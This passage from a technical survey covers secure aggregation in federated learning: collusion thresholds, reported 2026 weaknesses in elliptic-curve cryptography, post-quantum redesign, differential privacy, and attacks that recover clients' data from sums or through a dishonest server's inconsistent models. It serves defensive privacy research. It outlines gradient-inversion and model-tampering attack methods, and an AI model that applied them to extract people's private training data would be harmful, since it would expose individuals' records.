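\mathrm{View}(\text{server}, C) \;\approx\; \mathrm{Sim}\Big(\{x_i\}_{i \in C},\; \sum_{i \in U_3 \setminus C} x_i,\; U_1, \dots, U_5\Big).
$$

The view is everything the colluders hold or receive, and $\approx$ means that no feasible computation can tell the two sides apart with more than negligible advantage. $U_1$ to $U_5$ are the sets of clients that responded at each step. If fewer than $t$ masked updates arrive, the simulator can produce the view without even the sum, so a failed round reveals nothing about the honest clients' updates.

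### What the guarantee leaves out

This guarantee does not limit what someone can infer from the sum, because the simulator in the proof receives the sum as an input. For a keyboard model, Bonawitz and colleagues write that the server may still learn that one or more users typed a given word, though not which users.

The proof covers only the privacy of honest clients' inputs, not the correctness of the sum. A malicious client can submit numbers far outside the agreed range to gain disproportionate influence over the result. It can also hand out inconsistent shares, or send malformed messages that make enough other clients quit for the round to fail. Bonawitz and colleagues expected to notice an absurd total and repeat the round with other clients, but conceded that a client that merely doubled its real values would be hard to catch.

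Participants are not anonymous either. The simulator receives the lists of who responded at each step, so the proof does not show that these lists stay hidden. The protocol could hardly run without them, since clients use them to agree on masks and release the right shares.

### From eavesdroppers to colluding clients

Someone tapping the network is the easiest adversary to keep out. Bonawitz and colleagues assume that each client has a private, authenticated channel to the server, which in practice means TLS. With TLS intact, an eavesdropper does not learn even the sum. An eavesdropper who got past TLS would see the messages that the server sees, and could learn no more than an honest-but-curious server could.

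Any number of clients can collude without the server and still learn nothing from the protocol about anyone else's update. They never receive the others' masked updates, so this holds even if they have unlimited computing power. However, they receive the new shared model afterwards, and if the server made it by adding the average update to the old model, they can subtract the old model to find that average.

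An honest-but-curious server learns the sum of the clients' updates. If some clients collude with it, they can subtract their own updates and learn the sum of the rest. The threshold $t$ is the number of shares needed to recover a client's secrets, so there must be fewer than $t$ colluders. But the server also needs answers from $t$ clients to finish the round, so at most $n - t$ of the $n$ clients can drop out.

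A dishonest server requires a higher threshold, because it may try to get two conflicting lists of survivors approved. That takes $t$ signatures on each list, or $2t$ in all. An honest client signs only one list, while a colluding client will sign both. With $n_C$ colluders, the server can therefore collect at most $(n - n_C) + 2n_C = n + n_C$ signatures. The attack is impossible if

$$2t > n + n_C,$$

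which is the condition in the paper's theorem on dishonest servers. For 100 clients, the rules give these limits:

| Threshold $t$ | Dropouts allowed | Colluders allowed, honest-but-curious server | Colluders allowed, dishonest server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| 67 | 33 | 66 | 33 |
| 80 | 20 | 79 | 59 |
| 100 | 0 | 99 | 99 |

With 100 clients, a threshold of 67 and a dishonest server, the protocol withstands up to 33 colluding clients, because twice the threshold (134) must exceed the number of clients plus the number of colluders. Another 33 clients can lose their connections without stopping the round. At least 67 masked updates must arrive, and at most 33 of those come from colluders, so every sum the server obtains includes the updates of at least 34 honest clients.

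Colluders who refuse to answer count as dropouts. If all 33 stop responding in the last step, one more dropout makes the round fail, though no update leaks. A service whose phones rarely drop out could raise the threshold to 80 and withstand 59 colluders. Five hospitals that are always online could set the threshold to five, but then any one of them could halt training by not replying.

The setting in the bottom row of the table is secure only in a technical sense. If 99 of 100 clients collude with the server, the "sum" of the remaining updates is just the last client's update. In the three-client example, clients 1 and 3 can tell the server that they sent 12 and 7, and it subtracts both from 49 to get client 2's 30. The theorem still holds because the simulator also receives that 30 as "the sum of the rest". No protocol that delivers an exact sum can prevent this subtraction. The problem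 matters most in small consortia. In a group of three hospitals, two that share their updates with the server expose the third's. A client's protection depends on how many honest updates are mixed with its own, and the size of the cohort is only an upper limit on that number.

### Authentic keys

All of these thresholds count clients, so each client must be able to verify that the others exist. Suppose one phone requests the other clients' public keys and the server sends back 99 keys it generated itself. The phone then encrypts shares of its secrets to 99 phones that don't exist, and the server can decrypt the shares, rebuild the secrets and remove both masks from the update without the phone detecting anything unusual.

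To prevent this, Bonawitz and colleagues assume a public key infrastructure, a trusted directory where each client registers a signing key and nobody else can register one in its name. Clients sign the keys they use in a round, and other clients check the signatures against the directory. The server can then withhold messages between clients but can't alter or forge them. Without a directory, clients must trust the server to pass on their public keys honestly at the start.

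Hospitals in a consortium can exchange signing keys when they sign the contract. Phones have no built-in way to authenticate each other, so someone has to run a directory of their public keys. If the server's operator runs it, clients still have to trust the operator. A directory also can't show that its entries belong to separate real people, so a dishonest server can register fake clients.

The tests of the 2017 prototype covered only the honest-but-curious version, so its running times exclude the directory, the signatures and the round in which clients compare lists of survivors. Bonawitz and colleagues expected these to add only a little overhead.

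### Hard problems

Shamir secret sharing is secure without unproven assumptions, but the rest of the protocol relies on the assumed security of the pseudorandom generator, the encryption and the Diffie–Hellman key agreement. The key agreement matters most because it produces both the mask seeds and the keys that protect the shares.

The proof for an honest-but-curious server relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, under which someone who sees two clients' public keys, $g^a$ and $g^b$, but neither private key, cannot tell the hash of $g^{ab}$ from a random string. The proof for a dishonest server needs a stronger version, in which the attacker can also see the results of combining either client's private key with other public keys it chooses. That proof also treats a hash function as a perfectly random function, a common idealisation.

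These assumptions are about particular mathematical groups. In their research prototype, Bonawitz and colleagues used P-256, an elliptic curve that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised, and hashed the result with SHA-256. Deployed systems may use a different curve, but P-256 is one of the most widely used on the internet, and its security came into question in December 2026.

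### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. It said leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the NSA and two other US agencies jointly denied that this was an "immediate and widespread threat".

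Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, declined to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and that they are withholding their methods. A day later, Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government had named the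 affected standards or said whether the discoveries weaken them or break them completely.

Outsiders have tried to infer the missing details from the NSA's technical advice. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and the popular Curve25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The advice tells operators to look for a list of algorithms that includes every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521, but not RSA, an older method that relies on the difficulty of factoring. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be a significant threat only with a big advance in quantum hardware, and the agencies mention none.

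Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure that the list points to an attack. The NSA had already chosen P-384 and RSA (with keys of at least 3,072 bits) in earlier advice, so Hurst would expect the new advice to favour them anyway. This is a good objection, since the NSA presents the list as examples of algorithms it has not approved. But a little more evidence supports Valsorda. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who heard from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. They often apply it to any attack that takes less computation than expected, even one that nobody could run in practice.

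Nobody has publicly shown that P-256 is unsafe, and it would be wrong to report that secure aggregation has been broken. But it would be unwise to build a new system on P-256 now.

### Recording now, decrypting later

An attack on key agreement would also compromise rounds that have already finished. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. In secure aggregation, every message passes through the server, which could keep each client's public keys, encrypted shares and masked update. An intruder or a cloud provider with access to the server could do the same.

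By the end of a normal round, the server knows the private mask of every client whose update is in the sum, so only the pairwise masks still hide each update. Anyone who could compute a client's private key from its public key could use it with the other clients' public keys to regenerate all of that client's pairwise masks and subtract them.

In the version of the three-client example with private masks, client 1 sent 88, and the server later learned that its private mask was 50. An attacker who broke client 1's key years later would learn its two pairwise masks, 45 and 81. Subtracting all three masks from 88 gives client 1's input: $88 - 50 - 45 - 81 = -88$, or 12 modulo 100. The attacker needs no help from other clients, so a high threshold does not prevent this.

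The attacker has to break a separate key for each client in each round, because clients create new keys every time. If each break took a lot of computation, a phone's update would rarely be worth the effort. A hospital's might be, especially in a consortium with only a few keys to break. Each break would reveal one update, and the attacker would still have to reconstruct data from it, using that round's model and the kinds of attack described earlier.

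How much this matters depends on how long the data stays sensitive. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) contrasts government secrets that must be kept for 75 years or more with a history of Amazon purchases, which hardly anyone will care about by then. Medical data is closer to the government secrets. A diagnosis can matter for the rest of a patient's life, and genetic data can matter to the patient's children.

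### Replacing the key agreement

Post-quantum TLS would stop an outsider from reading recorded traffic, but the server decrypts that traffic on arrival. To protect recorded updates from the server, the key agreement between clients must also be post-quantum.

The smallest change would be to keep Diffie–Hellman and switch to P-384. The rest of SecAgg would work as before, with slightly longer keys. Valsorda thinks P-384 might be fine, but only as a stopgap, because attacks improve and a large quantum computer would break it too.

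A lasting fix means moving to ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for establishing shared keys. Valsorda and Hurst both recommend a hybrid that derives the shared key from ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve exchange, so that an attacker has to break both. Web browsers can make this change in a software update, but SecAgg needs some redesign. Two clients who have published Diffie–Hellman keys can compute their common seed without further messages, whereas ML-KEM requires one of them to create a ciphertext with the other's public key and send it, for every pair of clients.

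Replacing Diffie–Hellman with ML-KEM also changes recovery from dropouts. The server can use a missing client's Diffie–Hellman private key to rebuild every seed that client shared with others, but an ML-KEM private key would open only the ciphertexts the client had received, not those it had created. To fix this, each client could derive all the randomness it uses for the mask seeds from a single secret and give the other clients shares of that secret.

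Post-quantum key exchange would also make the messages larger. Bonawitz and colleagues allow 32 bytes for a public key, while the middle-sized version of ML-KEM has public keys of 1,184 bytes and ciphertexts of 1,088 bytes. Each client in SecAgg downloads two public keys for every other client. In a cohort of 1,024, this download would grow from about 65 KB to 2.4 MB, not counting the ciphertexts. For comparison, a masked update of a million entries is about 3.4 MB. The increase would be much smaller in protocols where each client has only a few neighbours.

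Signatures need replacing too, but the risk is different. A server that learns to forge signatures in 2030 cannot use them to recover clients' updates from a 2026 round, because the clients checked the signatures at the time. But it could forge signatures in a new round and insert its own keys. Hurst notes that adding new certificates does not remove this risk while clients still accept the old ones. Every client would have to stop trusting the old signing keys.

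None of these changes protects past rounds. Hurst writes that whoever recorded ordinary internet traffic "will still have their copy", and the same is true of anyone who recorded those rounds.

### The lattice result

Moving to ML-KEM replaces one mathematical assumption with another. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain lattice problems, which are the basis of ML-KEM and of several aggregation protocols that need only one message from each client. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the undisclosed weaknesses as unrelated to this work.

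In a typical lattice problem, someone multiplies a public table of numbers by a secret list and adds small random errors to the results. An attacker who sees the table and the results has to find the secret list. In an unstructured lattice, every entry in the table is random. In a structured lattice, one row determines many others, for example by shifting its entries along, which makes keys much smaller and calculations faster. This pattern also gives an attacker something to exploit, and Anthropic's attack applies to structured lattices.

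The attack is not practical. *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy, 2026) explains that the affected algorithms gain less strength than cryptographers had expected as keys grow, but only at impractically large key sizes. According to SMBlog, using the attack would take a quantum computer noticeably larger than the universe. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, found that the attack does not break ML-KEM, but the panel expects the attack to improve. Matishak and Martin quote Anthropic's summary that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

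For lattice-based aggregation, this means no known attack can unmask or decrypt the updates, using today's computers or any quantum computer anyone could plausibly build. The result is more relevant to some designs than others. The tested version of OPA multiplies each client's seed by a large table of random numbers, which is the unstructured kind of lattice problem. Homomorphic encryption, the technique behind Willow, generally uses structured lattices to keep ciphertexts small.

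The panel's finding about ML-KEM also doesn't automatically extend to aggregation. Aggregation schemes often use larger numbers, to leave room for the sum of many updates, and the hardness of a lattice problem depends on their size. Each scheme therefore needs its own estimate of how much computation the new attack would take. These estimates matter most when the updates come from medical records, because a server can store lattice ciphertexts for decades as easily as it can store masked updates.

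## What the sum still reveals

If the cryptography holds and every party follows the protocol, the server sees only the total of the participants' updates. Cryptographers call this input privacy because it hides what goes into a calculation. Secure aggregation does not provide output privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single participant from the result.

When two clients learn their sum, each can work out the other's value. If two hospitals hold 12 and 30, the first can subtract its own 12 from the total of 42 to get the other's 30. A third hospital helps a little, since each hospital can then work out only the sum of the other two.

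Even in larger groups, the result can still reveal who took part. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) describes a method for finding shared patterns in immune-cell data from several medical centres. Secure aggregation hides each centre's contribution, but the published patterns tend to fit the donors better than they fit other people. An attacker who already has someone's cell measurements can guess whether that person was a donor by checking how well the patterns fit those measurements. This attack, called membership inference, matters when taking part is itself sensitive, for example if every donor has the same disease.

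### Subtracting one round from another

Training produces a new sum every round, usually from a different cohort. Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 take part in one round with inputs of 12, 30 and 7, and only clients 1 and 2 take part in the next. If their inputs stay the same, the sums are 49 and 42, and the difference of 7 is client 3's input. In practice the inputs change, because the model has been updated and clients train on different batches. If clients 1 and 2 send 13 and 28 in the second round, the server gets 41 and estimates client 3's input as 8 instead of 7.

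The estimate's accuracy depends mainly on how many other clients there are and how much their updates vary between rounds. If each client's entry varies around a fixed value with standard deviation $s$, subtracting two sums that have $m$ clients in common leaves an error of about $s\sqrt{2m}$. This error is $2.8s$ with four other clients and $45s$ with 1,000. The server could average many such estimates, but with 1,000 other clients it would need about 2,000 independent pairs of rounds to reduce the error to $s$.

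The server can recover a client's input even when no two cohorts differ by exactly one client. If clients 1 and 2 add up to 42, clients 1 and 3 to 19, and clients 2 and 3 to 37, the server can add the first two sums, subtract the third, and halve the result to get client 1's input, 12. Each round adds another equation, and when the updates vary between rounds, the server can look for the values that best fit all the equations.

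Around 2021, So and colleagues, who also designed LightSecAgg, showed that a server that picks cohorts at random can isolate individual clients' models after a number of rounds proportional to the number of clients. They proposed putting clients into groups that always take part together, so that no combination of sums can separate a group's members. Around the same time, Lam and colleagues used least-squares fitting to estimate each client's average update, an attack they called gradient disaggregation. They also showed how to reconstruct who took part in each round when the attacker does not already know.

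Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, improved on this by estimating fewer numbers. A server that reconstructs a million-entry update makes a million estimates, each with its own error. If it only wants to know whether a client's data includes a particular record, it can use similar data of its own to compute updates with and without that record, then find the weighted sum of entries, or score, that best tells them apart. Because the score is linear, the score of the summed update equals the sum of the clients' scores. The server therefore has to separate only one or a few numbers per client instead of a million.

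This attack inferred membership more accurately than reconstructing whole updates did. It works best early in training, when one record still has a noticeable effect on the gradient. The server follows the protocol, so clients cannot detect the attack, and a client that knows who took part in each round can run it too. The attacker needs data that resembles the clients'. Kerkouche and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation gives "very limited privacy guarantees in practice".

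The risk is lower for phones, because most take part only once in training a given model and so appear in only one equation. A consortium of five hospitals that all join every round is also safe from this particular attack, because every equation has the same five unknowns. The clients most at risk are those that return often but not always, such as a few dozen institutions that each miss an occasional round.

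### Treating the cohort as one large batch

Other attacks need only one round. Perifanis and Pavlidis explain why in their study of sketches. If every client takes one plain gradient step with the same learning rate, the weighted average of the updates is exactly the gradient of one large batch containing everybody's data. An attacker can therefore treat the cohort as a single client and use attacks that work on large batches. The average no longer equals that gradient when clients take several steps or use different learning rates.

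*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) describes one such attack on text, named after orthogonal matching pursuit, a way of representing a signal as the sum of a few known pieces. The attack uses the gradients of the model's attention layers to find likely tokens and assembles them into candidate sentences. It then computes the gradient each candidate would produce and picks the small set whose gradients best add up to the observed one. On GPT-J-6B, an open language model with six billion parameters, it scored 76.4 out of 100 on a measure of how much text matches in the right order, for batches of 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens each. An earlier attack, DAGER, scored 31.6. The new attack recovered some meaningful text even from batches of 128.

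Several steps of local training did not stop the attack. On the smaller GPT-2, more than 90% of the tokens still matched with up to 20 passes over the client's data. But Li and Li's "aggregated" gradient comes from one client's batch, so their results are only indirect evidence of what an attacker might get from a sum over a cohort.

### Exact sentences from the average

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, did attack an average over several clients. Their attacker is an ordinary client that follows every rule. It receives the shared model before the round, $\theta_t$, and after it, $\theta_{t+1}$. With $c$ clients and a learning rate of $\eta$, it computes

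$$
G = \frac{\theta_t - \theta_{t+1}}{\eta}, \qquad R = \frac{cG - G_{\text{own}}}{c-1}.
$$

$G$ is the average gradient, $G_{\text{own}}$ is the attacker's own gradient, and $R$ is the average gradient of everyone else. Secure aggregation does not block this attack, because the only individual update the attacker needs is its own.

The attack then works in a loop.

1. It finds which tokens the other clients used. In many models, the non-zero rows in the vocabulary part of the gradient give them away, as in the earlier word-list example. In one test, this step found 866 of 921 tokens.
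2. It builds candidate sentences from those tokens, one token at a time. The gradient of the output layer contains traces of the contexts in which each token came next, and the attack combines these with the model's own sense of fluent text.
3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced. It accepts a candidate only if at least three of its tokens left traces of the expected form in $R$, all at about the same strength.
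4. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences from $R$ and starts again. Sentences that louder ones had drowned out can now appear.

The subtraction roughly doubled the number of sequences found. In a test with 128 sequences of movie-review text, the first pass found 51 and seven more passes found another 49.

Earlier attacks on text stopped working when the number of tokens approached the model's hidden dimension (the width of its layers). Shrikanth and colleagues recovered up to 80.2% of clients' sentences exactly from averages with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension. Two other attacks, DAGER and the team's own implementation of SOMP, recovered none exactly in any of the main tests. Shrikanth and colleagues' attack recovered a home address, phone numbers and a mention of a doctor's visit from Enron's emails, a public research collection.

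The main tests used three models, Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B, whose hidden dimensions are 768, 1,024 and 4,096. Between 4 and 32 clients contributed 8 to 128 sequences each, and most sequences were only 16 tokens long. In the basic setting each client sent a single gradient, and recovery was the same in 20 other settings with different learning rates and numbers of local steps. Recovery depended on the total amount of text, however many clients it came from. With a total of 512 eight-token sequences, the attack recovered 43.2% in the test that varied the number of clients and 40.8% in the test that varied the batch size.

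Many deployments would not meet the attack's conditions:

- **Amount of text.** Recovery falls towards zero as tokens accumulate. The largest test had 65,536 tokens. A cohort of 1,000 phones with 1,000 tokens each would have a million, almost 250 times GPT-J-6B's hidden dimension.
- **Length.** With Pythia-160M on emails, recovery was complete for sequences of up to 48 tokens and dropped sharply at 96. By then a third of the sentences that the attack accepted were wrong, whereas its main results contained no errors.
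- **Architecture.** The full attack needs a model whose attention and feed-forward layers work side by side. On GPT-2, where they work one after the other, a reduced version accepted 57 sentences across all the tests, of which 38 were exact. On Mistral-7B it recovered 7 sentences from 4 clients with 8 each.
- **Training method.** All the model's weights must be trained, and the method assumes no dropout in the machine-learning sense, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training. The attack also recovered nothing when the server used FedAdam, which rescales each entry of the average before applying it. This would not hinder the server itself, which has the sum before any rescaling.
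- **No noise.** Random noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested. Clipping the gradients, without noise, made no difference.

The tests also leave out the rounding to whole numbers that secure aggregation requires. Since even small amounts of noise defeated the attack, coarse rounding might too, but this would need testing before anyone relied on it. A small consortium that fine-tunes a suitable language model on short clinical notes could meet all the attack's other conditions.

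Recovering images, or even their labels, from a sum appears harder. When Perifanis and Pavlidis attacked sums of sketch updates, label recovery fell from 87.5% with one client to 75.0% with five or ten, below the 80.0% that spreading the guesses evenly over all the classes would have scored. The attack was probably weaker because they chose private sketches that were difficult for the model, while the attacker compared them with typical ones. With two or more clients, the attacker still never guessed either of the two classes that no client held. A similar attack on a hospital network might show that nobody in the cohort had a certain disease.

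### How much cover a cohort gives

*Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) shows that secure aggregation gives weak protection even when the server sees only the sum from a single round. In the attack, the server tries to tell which of two possible updates a client sent. The other clients' updates act as noise, but independent updates hide a single update poorly when the updates have many entries.

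A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that every entry of every update varies independently with standard deviation $s$. Two possible updates with $d$ entries then lie about $s\sqrt{2d}$ apart. The other $n-1$ clients blur the server's view along the line between them by only $s\sqrt{n-1}$. The separation, measured in standard deviations of the blur, is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n-1}}.
$$

With a million entries and 1,001 clients, this is about 45, so the server would practically never be wrong. With a million clients it is still 1.4, so the server would do better than guessing. Real entries are not independent, so the effective number of dimensions is smaller. The server must also know both candidate updates beforehand, so the attack can confirm a suspicion about a client's data but cannot discover the data.

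Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, reached a more reassuring result. They measured leakage as mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another on average. For one round with $N$ clients, each of which sends one gradient from a batch of $B$ examples, they proved that the sum reveals at most

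$$
\frac{d^*}{2}\log\frac{N}{N-1} + \frac{C d^*}{(N-1)B}
$$

about any client's update. Here $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which updates vary, and $C$ is a constant that depends on how the gradients are distributed. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to $1/N$, so doubling the cohort halves the bound. Clients that drop out or collude with the server do not count towards $N$. The bound on what the sums reveal about a client's data grows in proportion to the number of rounds in which the client takes part.

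The proof assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, and its model of the gradients excludes networks with common components such as ReLU. In experiments, the pattern held beyond these assumptions, including for clients with different kinds of data. With more than 20 clients and one pass of local training, each round leaked less than 0.1% of the information in a client's dataset. A standard reconstruction attack on images of digits also produced worse images as the number of clients grew.

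The two results are compatible. Both depend on the ratio of dimensions to clients, and a small percentage of a large dataset can still be a lot of information. In the digit experiments, each client had 1,200 images, and Elkordy and colleagues estimated that an image contains 567 bits. A tenth of a percent of a client's data is therefore about 680 bits, enough in principle to describe one image completely.

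Summing also does little to hide an unusual client's update. Suppose four clients send updates of (3, 5, 0), (2, 4, 0), (6, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 7), which sum to (12, 12, 7). The first two entries mix everyone's contributions, but the 7 comes from the fourth client alone, and it would stay 7 even if a million more clients joined with a zero in the last entry. That entry could correspond to a rare surname in a language model, or to a rare disease in a hospital model.

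Elkordy and colleagues give an example of this kind to show that secure aggregation alone cannot guarantee privacy in the worst case. They consider such cases very unlikely in practice, because clients with similar data tend to have updates that vary in the same directions. That is reasonable for typical clients, but people who would be harmed most by exposure often have unusual data.

*Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) examines when the other updates could provide a worst-case guarantee. The strength of the guarantee depends on how much the sum varies in the direction where it varies least. If it does not vary at all in some direction, as with the last entry in the example, there is no guarantee without added noise.

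### Differential privacy

Differential privacy supplies the worst-case guarantee by adding noise deliberately. Let $D$ be a cohort's data and $D'$ the same data with one client's contribution replaced by zeros. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$
\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.
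$$

Differential privacy limits how much more likely any result can become because a particular client took part. $\varepsilon$ sets the limit, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a client contributed. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and ignoring $\delta$, seeing the result can raise this to at most 62%. With $\varepsilon = 10$, it could rise to 99.995%, so the guarantee means little. The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows and however unusual the client is.

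To achieve this, each client first clips its update, shrinking it if necessary so that its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most $C$. No client can then move the sum by more than $C$. Adding normally distributed noise to every entry of the sum gives the guarantee, for $\varepsilon$ below 1, if the standard deviation is at least

$$
\sigma = \frac{C\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.
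$$

With $C = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta$ of one in a million, $\sigma$ is 10.6.

The definition can also protect a single record, such as one patient, instead of everything a client holds. These protections are nearly equivalent for a phone, since all the data belongs to one person. They differ greatly for a hospital, where protecting one patient takes less noise but does not stop the sum from revealing facts about the hospital as a whole.

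### Sharing out the noise

If the server adds the noise after computing the sum, this protects the published model against curious clients, such as the attacker Shrikanth and colleagues describe, but the server has already seen the exact sum. If each client adds enough noise to protect its own update, clients don't have to trust the server, but all their noise accumulates in the sum.

Secure aggregation allows a better arrangement, in which each client adds only part of the noise the sum needs. The variances of independent noise add, so the total noise from $n$ clients has a standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$ times that of each client's noise. With 10,000 clients, each can add noise with a standard deviation of 0.106 to give the sum the $\sigma$ of 10.6 from above.

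| | Noise each client adds | Noise in the sum | Noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client protects itself alone | 10.6 | 1,060 | 0.106 |
| Clients share out the noise | 0.106 | 10.6 | 0.00106 |

Splitting the noise among the clients leaves 100 times less of it in the sum for the same guarantee about the sum. Noise of only 0.106 would give an update little protection if the server could read it. The masks prevent the server from reading individual updates, and the noise limits what the sum reveals.

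Gilbert (2022), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need*, proposes dropping the masks and having each client add heavier noise, which averaging dilutes. This design does not depend on the server to run a protocol honestly. But Gilbert sets the noise high enough to defeat known reconstruction attacks, which is a weaker aim than differential privacy. Clients that wanted a formal guarantee without secure aggregation would be in the first row of the table.

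The masks work on whole numbers, so the noise must too. Rounding normal noise would complicate the proof, because a sum of rounded normal values does not itself follow a rounded normal distribution. In 2021, Kairouz, Liu and Steinke designed a method that instead uses the discrete Gaussian, a whole-number version of the normal distribution. The sum of discrete Gaussian values stays very close to a discrete Gaussian. The modulus must also be large enough to hold the sum with the noise added.

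### What the noise costs in accuracy

Elkordy and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier with 1,000 clients and noise added by the server. Accuracy was below 50% at $\varepsilon = 10$ and above 90% at $\varepsilon = 5{,}000$, which gives no practical privacy guarantee. They argue that a large cohort with very little noise gives the same low average leakage without the loss of accuracy.

These figures make differential privacy look worse than it is. The team clipped the combined update to a length of 1 and did not reduce the noise as the cohort grew. By their formula, the noise at $\varepsilon = 10$ has a standard deviation of 0.38 per entry. Across the model's roughly 7,850 entries, the noise has a length of about 34, while the update's length is at most 1. If each client had clipped its own update to a length of 1 before averaging, no client could have moved the average by more than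 0.001, and the same guarantee would have needed one-thousandth of the noise.

Even correctly set noise can be larger than the average update. In the table's second row, the noise in the average is 0.00106 per entry. For a model with a million entries, the noise vector has a length of about 1.06, while the average update has a length of at most 1. The noise varies randomly from round to round and partly cancels during training, while the useful signal accumulates. But a large model still needs bigger cohorts, a weaker privacy guarantee or fewer trainable weights.

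To keep the same overall privacy guarantee, a client that takes part in $T$ rounds needs $\sqrt{T}$ times as much noise in each round. For example, a hospital that joins 100 rounds needs ten times as much noise per round as a phone that joins once.

Adding noise reduces accuracy most in small groups, where the sum also gives each member the least protection. With five hospitals, the same $\sigma$ of 10.6 leaves noise of 2.1 per entry in the average, 2,000 times as much as with 10,000 phones. Kerkouche and colleagues note that many companies are reluctant to use differential privacy for this reason, especially in projects with few participants. Protecting only individual records would require less noise, but these companies also want to hide general facts about their data.

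### When noise goes missing

If each client adds only its exact share of the required noise, every dropout removes some of it. With 10% of the clients gone, the noise in the sum falls by about 5%, and $\varepsilon$ rises by about 5%. With 30% gone, $\varepsilon$ rises by about 20%. The guarantee weakens gradually, but the clients still get less privacy than they agreed to.

Colluding clients do more harm than clients that drop out, because they can tell the server exactly what noise they added. The server can then subtract it, leaving only the honest clients' noise to protect the sum. A client might also leave out its noise because of a bug or to get a more accurate model. The masks hide the omission from everyone else, and the whole cohort loses protection.

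The simplest remedy is to plan for the worst case. In the earlier example of 100 clients with a threshold of 67 and up to 33 colluders, every sum includes at least 34 honest updates. If each client adds noise of $\sigma/\sqrt{34}$, those 34 together supply the full $\sigma$. When all 100 clients are honest and stay to the end, the sum has about 1.7 times the required noise.

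## When the server is dishonest

Bonawitz and colleagues proved that SecAgg protects updates even from a server that deviates from the protocol, but their proof covers only the messages used to compute the sum. The server also controls the model that clients train and chooses the clients for each round. It can abuse either power to make a correctly computed sum reveal one client's update.

In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) trace the problem to the fact that protocols for adding private numbers assume nobody can tamper with an honest participant's number. In federated learning the server can tamper with it, because each client computes its update from the model the server sends. Pasquini and colleagues' attacks exploit this and would succeed even if a perfectly trustworthy third party did the adding.

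### Different models for different clients

Suppose the server wants client 2's update. It sends client 2 the ordinary model and sends clients 1 and 3 a model whose ReLU neurons all output zero. Such neurons contribute nothing to the gradient, so clients 1 and 3 compute updates of 0 instead of 12 and 7. The masks still cancel, and the total is 30, which is client 2's input.

The attack works because clients don't know which model the others received. A larger cohort doesn't help, since the other clients' updates are all zero and add nothing to the sum. The server needs no accomplices and no prior knowledge of anyone's data. It gets one client's whole update per round, and it can mix these rounds with honest ones. It can then try to reconstruct the client's data as if there had been no secure aggregation.

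Clients with the silent model could easily notice that training had no effect, so Pasquini and colleagues designed an attack that is harder to detect. It uses only two of the model's parameters, about 0.0007% of the network they tested. These parameters receive a gradient in the target's copy only if a particular record is in the batch, and they never receive one in the other clients' copies. The rest of the sum looks normal, but the server can use these two entries to determine whether the target trained on that record.

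In tests on three collections of small images, the signal appeared every time the record was present. It sometimes also appeared when the batch contained a similar image. Overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and above 96% in the worst setting.

Differential privacy helps only if someone other than the server adds the noise, because a dishonest server can leave it out. If each client adds a share of the noise, those with the silent model still add theirs, so the sum carries the full amount. The formal guarantee for the target then still holds, but the server knows that anything it learns is about that one client.

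### Models that make updates legible

A server can also exploit clients while sending them all the same model, because they train whatever layers and weights they receive. As the first examples of reconstruction showed, a simple division recovers a record exactly if no other record activates the same neuron. This happens by luck in an ordinary network, but *Robbing the Fed* (Fowl, Geiping and colleagues, 2021) added a layer that sorts records into many narrow groups, for example by a photo's average brightness, so that many groups contain only one record.

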